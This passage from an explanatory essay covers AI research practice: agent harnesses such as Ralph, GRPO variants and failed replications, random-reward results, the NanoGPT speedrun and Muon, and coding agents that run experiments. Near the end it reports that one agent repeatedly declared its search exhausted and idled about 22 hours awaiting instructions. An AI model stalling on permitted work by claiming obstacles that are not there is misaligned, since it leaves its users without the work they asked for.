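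Training the model can fix the same problem as changing the program. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) compared small Qwen models with and without LoRA adapters in an unchanged program. With the adapters, the model with 4 billion weights finished more of its tasks and got stuck in loops less often. An improvement to the program may therefore be useful only until the next model arrives, so a tinkerer who finds one can gain a real lead without having a lasting effect.

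### Ralph, OpenClaw and recursive language models

Individuals have nevertheless continued to spread new kinds of agent program. One of the simplest is Ralph, which the software developer Geoffrey Huntley named after a character in *The Simpsons*. It starts a coding agent with a page of instructions, waits for it to stop, and restarts it with the same page for as long as the user likes. Each time, the agent begins with an empty history and uses the project's files to work out what remains to be done, so its context window never has to hold hours of old output.

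In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) recalls seeing Huntley demonstrate the method to about 15 people in June 2025. Huntley published it in July and used it to build a programming language. Dex's own results were mixed. Ralph built a bad personal task manager because the specifications it had written for itself were wrong. It also spent six hours reorganising a website's code. Colleagues liked the result but never used it because it conflicted with other people's changes.

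Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code in December 2025, about six months after the demonstration. According to VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name*, the plugin works inside a single session and sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish. Dex objected that the plugin missed the point of Ralph, which was to divide the work into small pieces, each with a fresh context. By mid-2026, Codex and Claude Code both had a goal mode that keeps an agent working until it meets a stated condition. No laboratory is known to have hired Huntley.

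The evidence that Ralph helps is weak. Li and colleagues found that it completed 8% of projects, compared with 18% to 24% for the companies' own long-running modes, though they present these as results for particular set-ups rather than a controlled test. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents at least 12 hours for each task, and continuous work beat independent restarts. Ralph's restarts are only partly independent, because each run inherits the project's files but loses whatever the agent learned and didn't write down. Huntley was early with a simple way to keep an agent working for hours, but neither study shows that Ralph lets a model do more than it otherwise could.

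The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and passes them to a model, usually through an API. It became very popular in early 2026, and OpenAI hired Steinberger that February. No one appears to have shown that a model can complete harder tasks in OpenClaw than in other programs. People liked it because it was convenient, and OpenAI may have wanted Steinberger for his sense of what people would use.

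These inventors belonged to a small circle. In October 2025, Dex presented Ralph at a gathering of coding-agent enthusiasts in San Francisco, which Steinberger had come from Austria to co-host. As with longer context windows, a few people who knew one another's work came up with the ideas, and many more people tried them out.

Recursive language models came from a university and have better evidence behind them. Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT described the method in October 2025, and the first experiments needed only API access. The program keeps a very long text outside the prompt and lets the model write code to search it, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece. On a difficult test with inputs of about 132,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini used this way gave more than twice as many correct answers as the larger GPT-5 reading the whole text at once.

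It is unclear whether the largest laboratories learned anything from this. Claude Code could already hand work to other copies of the model, although it didn't treat the user's prompt as data to search. Zhang and Khattab then trained a model for the method, as developers had done for chains of thought and tool use. They needed access to the weights, so they used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After training, it scored about 28% higher on average in the same program.

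## Reinforcement learning variants after DeepSeek-R1

Training has repeatedly replaced tricks that users first applied from outside the model, and much of that training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 showed how well this could work in September 2024. It reasoned at length before answering and was much better at maths and programming than earlier models, but OpenAI kept the training method secret.

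In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Within days, Moonshot AI described a similar approach in its report on Kimi k1.5. So at least three companies had found that this kind of training worked, although DeepSeek and Moonshot already knew from o1 that something like it was possible.

After DeepSeek-R1, outsiders could train reasoning models themselves. Over the next year, they and companies published dozens of replications and modified algorithms. Many of the reported gains disappeared in retests.

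### How GRPO works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek gave its base model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format, without showing it how to reason. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

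The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in early 2024. The usual algorithm until then, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO saves that cost by comparing several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
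3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers to a question get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

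GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training, which is known as clipping. With a limit of 20%, there is no further gain in the training objective from raising a token's probability above 1.2% if it started at 1%, or above 60% if it started at 50%.

### TinyZero and Open-R1

Within days of R1's release, a Berkeley group led by doctoral student Jiayi Pan published TinyZero, which applied R1's training method to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion weights learned to propose solutions and check them, and the group reported a cost of under $30.

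Someone could have run this experiment months earlier, since GRPO and suitable base models were already public. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had used similar rewards in one stage of training its Tülu 3 model in November 2024. But no outsider is known to have published a result like R1-Zero's before DeepSeek did. Many people who tried to guess how o1 worked had looked at more complicated ideas, such as searching through partial solutions or scoring every step of the reasoning. They probably had enough people and compute but lacked confidence that the simple method would work.

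A full replication was harder. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* announced an attempt about a week after R1 came out. In TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025), one of the project's engineers complained that DeepSeek had released R1 without an "open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models". The project had three steps: copy R1's abilities into small models, reproduce R1-Zero, and reproduce the whole process from base model to finished model.

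By late May 2025, Hugging Face's *Open R1* had completed only the copying, according to its project page. The team had fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 350,000 of R1's solutions. It scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own model of that size. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 89.0%, compared with 93.5% for DeepSeek's model.

The team also retested six small models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's output. Most scores were close to the ones DeepSeek had published, though the largest model scored 63% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's reported 70%. This work gave other people a reason to trust the published scores and a program for testing their own models, but it added no new capability.

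Outsiders needed open weights to do reinforcement learning, but not necessarily R1's, and most used Alibaba's much smaller Qwen models. Copying R1 required only its written solutions, which people could also get through DeepSeek's API.

### What the variants changed

Four of the best-known variants appeared within six months:

| Variant | Published | Made by | Problem it addresses | Main change |
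| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | March 2025 | ByteDance, with Tsinghua University and others | Groups with identical rewards teach nothing, and the answers lose variety | Replaces those groups, lets unlikely tokens gain more, and counts every token equally |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | Sea AI Lab, part of a large Singapore company, with two universities | Very easy and very hard questions get extra weight, and long wrong answers get too small a penalty | Stops dividing by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer |
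| CISPO | June 2025 | MiniMax | Clipping can make the model ignore rare but important tokens | Caps their influence but keeps them |
| GSPO | July 2025 | Alibaba | Training can become unstable, especially in models that send different tokens through different parts of the network | Clips according to the probability of the whole answer |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula that shows the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers per question, a model might get one question right once and another right eight times. Other things being equal, the first question has about 23% as much influence on training as the second without the division, and 48% with it. Whether this increase is a defect depends on whether one wants the model to concentrate on questions it rarely gets right.

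*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that GSPO is equivalent to GRPO if the model trains only on answers it has just generated. The choice between them matters only when the model has changed since generating the answers, which is common in large training runs because reusing answers saves time.

The variants overlap a good deal. DAPO and Dr. GRPO came out about a week apart, and both changed how the algorithm averages over long answers, so neither team can have sped up that correction by much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two of five parts replaced. It lists one that uses the median instead of the mean, one that favours answers unlike the others in the group, and one that rewards the model for stopping early when it has the right answer.

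Companies developed or helped develop all four variants in the table, and universities contributed to two of them. Academics and small groups developed many of the lesser-known variants. They typically demonstrated their gains on small Qwen models and short maths tests.

### Gains that disappeared

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable such tests were in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 points across the tests and was particularly large on the shortest ones. Running the same model on a different computer cluster could change its AIME score by up to eight points.

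They then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs for each AIME score. The table includes AIME 2025, a new set of questions that came out after the Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **DeepSeek's small model, 1.5 billion weights** | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| STILL-3, trained from it | 34.7% | 24.0% |
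| FastCuRL, trained from it | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights** | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Oat-Zero, trained from it | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| LIMR, trained from it | 30.7% | 7.8% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that DeepScaleR, from a group led by Berkeley researchers, was the only model trained from DeepSeek's that had made robust gains across benchmarks.

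This may slightly underrate STILL-3 and FastCuRL. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, and by that standard both models' gains on AIME 2024 look larger than chance would produce. But repeated runs can't correct for having too few questions, and STILL-3's gain mostly disappeared on the 2025 exam.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the Qwen base models. Oat-Zero, which the Dr. GRPO team trained with its own method, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from the base model's 64.3%. But Alibaba's conventionally fine-tuned version scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, an open replication of R1-Zero by the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, outperformed Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same base on five of six benchmarks.

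Fine-tuning on R1's solutions gave more dependable results than modifying GRPO. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model that outsiders fine-tuned this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

### The best of many useless variants

Suppose 100 people each invent a variant that makes no difference, and each tests it once on AIME 2024. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of five points, the best of the 100 scores will be about 12.5 points too high on average. A model that solves 29% of the questions would seem to solve 41%. If each person averages ten runs, the excess falls to about four points.

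As with merged models on a leaderboard, luck can inflate the best published score without anyone cheating, because people with disappointing results don't publish them. The same thing can happen when one researcher tries 100 settings and reports the best. Luck from the random seed is also independent across trials, so even if 100 people try nearly the same idea, the best score still benefits from 100 separate draws.

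*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports every run of a new variant called Sign. On GSM8K with groups of eight answers, Sign scored 93.6% with seed 42, while Dr. GRPO scored 82.2%. With four other seeds, Sign scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, only about two points above Dr. GRPO's average. On MATH-500, where an earlier test had favoured Sign, it averaged 29.3% in this comparison and Dr. GRPO averaged 32.3%. A less careful team could have published only the run with seed 42, a popular choice among programmers, and reported a gain of more than 11 points.

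Other researchers have also begun to use more runs. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests its own variant with five seeds and reports statistically significant gains over GRPO of 5.6 to 9.6 points. These gains are unlikely to be due to lucky seeds, though an independent replication would still help.

### Random rewards

More runs can't correct an error that affects every run the same way. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. According to an earlier version of their abstract, rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the right format raised it by 13.8.

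Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can strengthen behaviours that are already common. One such behaviour was reasoning by writing code without running it, which rose from 65% to more than 90% of answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, often gained nothing from the same training.

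If random rewards could raise Qwen's score by more than 20 points, a gain of that size on Qwen alone was little evidence for any particular algorithm. Replications on Qwen didn't help, since they repeated the original error. A useful replication has to change whatever might have caused the result, which in this case was the model.

Low starting scores were another problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported scores for the untrained model well below those in Alibaba's own releases or in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did under proper testing. Part of the apparent gain came from learning the answer format, which a better prompt could have achieved without training. The *Spurious Rewards* team later found a meaningless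 prompt that by itself raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, apparently meaning percentage points (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*).

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence for contamination, the possibility that the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything. They also cite an experiment by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain.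 The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results are hard to reconcile.

The effect was embarrassing for many earlier papers, but it has become a way to look for abilities a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test how much a model can improve without feedback on whether its answers are right. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before them.

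### Larger and more careful comparisons

A method that really works on a small model may still fail in a long training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours at Meta and several universities on this question. They described a model's score after an amount of training compute C with the curve

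score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

A method that leads early can have a lower ceiling. In an invented example, two methods start at 30% with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its starting score to that ceiling in 1,000 processor-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 processor-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the scores are 40% and 37.5%, so an outsider with that budget would pick the first method. After 10,000 hours the second method leads by 53% to 48%.

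Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, but could usually predict the outcome of a long run from its first half. Three runs of their final recipe had ceilings within about two percentage points of one another, which gave them a margin of error for judging other changes. Their main comparisons used a model with 8 billion weights:

- GSPO and CISPO reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO in the first comparison. Once the team had made its other improvements, DAPO reached a similar ceiling but less efficiently.
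- Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, made little difference.
- Leaving out groups with identical rewards raised the ceiling, which supports the reasoning behind DAPO, though DAPO also replaces those groups with new ones.
- Doing the last calculation in the model with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. MiniMax had discovered the rounding problem that this solves.

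The precision fix helped more than most of the new formulas, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had combined all its improvements. The final recipe used only existing methods, and the team's contribution was finding which ones worked together. The team confirmed this in a run of 100,000 processor-hours, about as much as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

Dr. GRPO may still help elsewhere. *NoRD* (2026), a study of a driving model, found that Dr. GRPO beat GRPO on all but one component of the driving score. Its advantage was largest in situations where the model's attempts varied widely in quality.

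*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), one of the most careful retests of 2026, used far less computing time. It compared algorithms in about 240 runs that took 235 processor-hours in total. Most of the algorithms were variants of DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Li ran 20 versions of DPO, including the original, with five seeds each. The best variant beat the original by 4.1 points on GSM8K, with a p-value of 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 77 comparisons. This would look convincing in a paper that tested only one variant, but Li tested 19, and after correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than the original.

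Li also found that the ranking changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of the main DPO-type methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the best on one with 7 billion. However, a software bug had made runs with different seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated only the experiments on smaller models, so the result for the larger model amounts to a single run.

Retests can be wrong too. CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues chose as the best method, failed in Li's experiments, scoring 5% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-weight model. CISPO may not suit such a small model, or Li's implementation may have had a fault. One failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a method that has worked elsewhere.

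### Do more searchers produce more reliable discoveries?

More searchers can produce more real discoveries and still make any one claim less believable. Suppose that people try 100 variants, of which five really help. A typical test detects 80% of the good ones and wrongly approves 5% of the useless ones. Now suppose that another 900 variants arrive and only nine of them help, because people had tried the most promising ideas first:

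| Variants tried | Good ones that pass one test | Useless ones that pass one test | Good ones that also pass a second test | Useless ones that also pass a second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 49 | 9 | 2.5 |

With ten times as many variants, the number of good ones that pass a single test almost triples, but the share of claims that are true falls from 46% to 19%. A laboratory that has time to try only ten of the published methods would therefore pick fewer good ones than it would from the smaller set. If someone independently retests every success, the share of true claims rises to 93% with the original number of variants and 78% with ten times as many. The second test also rejects a few good variants, but removing nearly all the bad ones is worth that loss.

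Outsiders are well placed to do this checking when developers publish their models' weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who worked at universities, could retest other people's models on one rented processor at a time because the weights were public. The *Spurious Rewards* team could find the problem with Qwen because the weights of Qwen, Llama and OLMo were all available. If a company kept a reasoning model's weights private, hardly anyone outside it could have done the same tests.

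Most of the rewards go to people who publish something new, and a retest that finds no difference attracts less attention than a new variant with its own name. Under those conditions, adding more people mainly adds untested claims. Until someone has tested the existing variants, using a few hundred processor-hours to test one, as Li's study did, could help the field more than creating another.

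## The NanoGPT speedrun and automated experimenters

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Whoever sets a record publishes the code, and that record becomes the baseline the next contestant has to beat. People who publish a GRPO variant, by contrast, mostly choose their own baseline.

### How the contest works

Keller Jordan, then working outside the large laboratories, started the contest in 2024. His *modded-nanogpt* defines the task as training a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight H100 processors. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had written a free program that reached that loss in 45 minutes with a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

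Contestants may change the architecture, the training algorithm and the low-level code, but not the text. Because the loss varies with the random seed, they have to repeat the run until there is less than a 1% chance that luck explains the result.

| Date | Time | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new training algorithm |
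| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A faster way to compute attention, among other things |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many smaller changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | Many more |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | A lookup table of phrases |

The last speedrun time comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), published on 28 October. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, and Brunborg counts nearly 100 by the end of October.

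Contestants train a model from scratch, so they need public code, public text and a little money, but not released weights. Eight H100s cost about $24 an hour, according to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026). At that price, a 45-minute run costs $18 and an 81-second run costs 54 cents. Three Yale students set the 81.2-second record for a class project. According to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), they improved the time by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments.

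Most records are improvements of about that size. Brunborg lists more than 70 improvements between January 2025 and the last two records, and about two-thirds of them cut the time by less than 1.5%. Two came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the library that runs the training. Another applied YaRN, the context-extension method from 2023, during training. Then somebody combined several changes and cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and Brunborg cut it to 6.7.

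Brunborg's idea was to use the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens followed each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This works because web text is repetitive. Passages from *Moby-Dick* and similar texts occur only one to five times in the table's source. On these passages, the record model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the gain, however, came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

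It is hard to say how useful this would be outside the contest. The system now stores some information in a table instead of in the weights. A large model trains on far more text and has already memorised many common phrases, so the table would probably help it less.

### How Muon works

Muon is the contest's best-known product. It is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change the weights after each batch of training text. The usual choice is AdamW, which sets the size of the step separately for each weight, based on that weight's recent history. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights, W, as one object:

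1. Compute the gradient G, a matrix that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight.
2. Update a running average of the gradients, M = μ × M + G, where μ is a number such as 0.95.
3. Replace M with the nearest orthogonal matrix, O.
4. Take the step W = W − η × O, where η is the learning rate.

The third step is the unusual one. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In practice M has a few very strong directions and many weak ones. An orthogonal matrix has a strength of 1 in every direction. If M had two directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1, a step along M would move the weights 100 times as far in the first as in the second, whereas Muon would move them equally far in both. Jordan suspects that the weak directions matter for learning and that other optimizers neglect them.

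Finding O exactly is slow on graphics processors. Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration, after scaling M so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each round turns a singular value s into

3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Jordan chose the coefficients to raise small values quickly. The value never settles at exactly 1, but he found that anything from about 0.7 to 1.2 works just as well.

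Parts of this were already known. Google researchers had published Shampoo, a closely related optimizer, in 2018. Tuddenham and colleagues at the University of Southampton had orthogonalised gradients in 2022, but they took the running average afterwards and used a slower exact method. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse of MIT had pointed out the connection between Shampoo and orthogonal matrices, and suggested the iteration, shortly before Jordan used it. They later worked with him on Muon.

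Several people therefore came close to discovering Muon, but it did not come from a large group. It was the third entry in the record list, and the first two were by Karpathy and Jordan. Dozens of people joined later, but their refinements of Muon made much less difference than Muon itself. In Brunborg's list, replacing Newton–Schulz with a newer iteration called Polar Express saved 0.3%, and a variant called NorMuon saved 0.6%.

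### Muon in larger models

A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared speedrunning to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, and thought it unlikely to help the leading companies much. The post acknowledges that not all of the improvements will carry over to larger models. But a company had already used the Muon optimizer at a very large scale.

In February 2025, four months after Muon's first record, Moonshot AI published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. Its researchers, who included RoPE's inventor Jianlin Su, found that larger models required two additions to Muon. One was weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights so they don't grow too large. The other was a correction that keeps the typical size of a step the same for matrices of different shapes. They reported that with both additions, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW using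 about 52% of the compute. They used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

That July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Using Muon at this size had caused a new problem in which some attention scores grew out of control during training. The team added a rule that shrinks the query and key weights whenever a score exceeds a limit, and then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, used Muon to train GLM-4.5.

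Moonshot's estimate of the saving is much higher than that of the most careful academic retest. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang (2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one separately. They found that many earlier papers had compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one common set-up for small models, changing only AdamW's learning rate made it up to twice as fast, matching the largest speedup claimed for any of the new optimizers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

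If that decline continued, Muon would have no advantage over AdamW at the size of Kimi K2. But Qiu and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the decline depends on how researchers adjust the settings as the model grows. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when the learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly, but its lead vanished quickly when they weren't. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

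The gain is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. A speed-up of 1.1 saves 9% of the compute, 1.4 saves 29%, and Moonshot's figure saves 48%. Even a 9% saving is worth $9 million on a $100 million training run. Moonshot also had good reason to test an optimizer from a hobby contest before training a trillion-weight model with it, although it published no AdamW run of that size for comparison.

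Nobody is known to have published an equivalent of Muon independently, so we can't measure directly how much sooner the field had it because of Jordan. A year or two is a reasonable guess, since Shampoo was already in the literature and several people were close to the idea. OpenAI hired Jordan soon after he published Muon, so at least one leading laboratory could ask him about it directly.

Smaller projects have also benefited from the speedrun. Karpathy maintains *nanochat*, a free program for training a small chatbot, with a leaderboard modelled on the speedrun. In January 2026 he said that many of its recent improvements came from the speedrun. By then he could spend about $73 to train a model that outperformed the largest GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 to train in 2019.

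### What happens when more people enter

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on the programming site TopCoder, in which small groups of programmers competed to solve the same problem. Adding entrants has two opposite effects. Each programmer has less chance of winning and so tries less hard, but the group is more likely to include somebody with an exceptional solution.

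An invented example shows why the effect of adding entrants depends on the problem. The best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical attempt, and the best of 20 is 1.87 better. Suppose that going from 10 entrants to 20 lowers everyone's score by 5 points because each puts in less effort. On a routine problem, where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the larger group gains only 3.3 points from the extra attempts, which is less than the 5 it loses. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the gain is about 10 points and outweighs the loss.

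Boudreau and colleagues found this pattern. They treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on several areas of knowledge, because the way to approach it was then less obvious. Extra competitors lowered performance on the less uncertain problems but raised the best score on the most uncertain ones. They also had less effect on effort when the problem was more uncertain.

The speedrun includes both predictable and uncertain problems. Rewriting a calculation so that the processor does it faster takes skill but is fairly predictable, and a few good engineers could do most of it. Looking for a better optimizer is more uncertain, so extra people should help more. The comparison with TopCoder is loose because its programmers were competing for one result against the clock, whereas a speedrunner who loses a record can try for the next one.

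Boudreau and Lakhani later tested the contest's other main feature, that everyone sees the best code so far, in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015). Entrants, again on TopCoder, had two weeks to write a program that identifies the pieces making up the genes of immune cells. The contest attracted 733 people, of whom 122 submitted a total of 654 programs. The organisers counted 89 different approaches.

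The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, people could see and reuse one another's programs during the contest. In the second, nothing became public until the end. The third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. With disclosure from the start, fewer people took part and those who did put in less work, presumably because a rival could copy whatever they submitted. Their programs still scored better, since people could improve the best one instead of starting again. But participants tried fewer approaches and converged on the ones that had done well early.

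The speedrun is an extreme case of early disclosure, and its long run of 1% improvements looks like what we would expect from the experiment. Changing one part of the current record takes little work, but someone with a different design has to retune everything before it can compete. This might put AdamW at a disadvantage, since contestants have spent two years fitting the rest of the program to Muon.

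Yet the largest jump came after two years of open work and may be partly a result of it. A record-setting run in early 2026 added a small table of information about pairs of adjacent tokens, combining an idea from 2017 with one from DeepSeek. This saved 5.3%. The 39.9-second record used a table with 84.6 million rows, and Brunborg's is even larger. Two weeks would have been too short for this kind of progress, so the experiment may understate how much disclosure can help.

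### Agents join the search

Coding agents can now do much of what a speedrunner does, so one person with enough processors can add searchers at will. Early agents weren't very good at it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent started with the program behind one record and had to produce the next improvement, sometimes with hints about what it was. The reasoning was that an agent should be able to reproduce known findings before anyone expects it to make new ones. According to a summary of the benchmark, even the best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up that people had achieved.

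Agents then began to contribute to real records, and four from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an agent alongside a person. Start-ups had built all four agents for machine-learning research. One of them, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which made this kind of search available to anyone with one GPU. An agent edits a short training program, trains a small model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the result is better, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. The agent can run about a hundred experiments a night.

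Karpathy left an agent working on nanochat for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, or 3%. Several corrected his oversights, such as a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse. When he applied all 20 to a model twice as deep, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, so most of the gain was real, although with 700 attempts some of the changes could have helped only by chance.

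Others pooled their efforts in autoresearch@home, which got the score on Karpathy's task down to 0.9372 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. In June 2026 the start-up Recursive reported in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its automated system had reached 0.9109, equivalent to training 1.3 times as fast. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* adds that the system also beat the community's score when it started from a plain model with AdamW, reaching 0.9344. In that case it could not simply have built on the community's best program, though the underlying language model had probably been trained on descriptions of many of the same tricks.

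Recursive's system also completed the speedrun in 77.5 seconds, when the best human time was 79.7 seconds. Brunborg's list shows contestants at 76.3 seconds a few records later.

### Do agents repeat one another's ideas?

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out processors and trains open models, has published the most detailed record of what such agents try. The company used a version of the speedrun that fixes everything except the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds.

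Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code worked on the speedrun for two weeks, making about 10,000 training runs and using 14,000 processor-hours. Opus got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, while the best human entry needed 2,990.

Both agents relied heavily on other people's work. They could read the contest's public submissions, and both agents' best recipes included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon posted by a contestant called nilin. Opus found it only because the staff restarted the agent, which then looked at the latest submissions. In a separate phase, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline.

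The agents also had trouble organising the search. Codex tested two nearly identical variants of Muon 74 hours apart. Both agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the company had Opus remove parts from its best recipe and retune the rest, the record improved by about 20 steps. In its first session, Opus repeatedly declared the search exhausted and spent about 22 hours in total waiting for instructions. The staff intervened around 100 times, though mostly to ask what an agent was doing.

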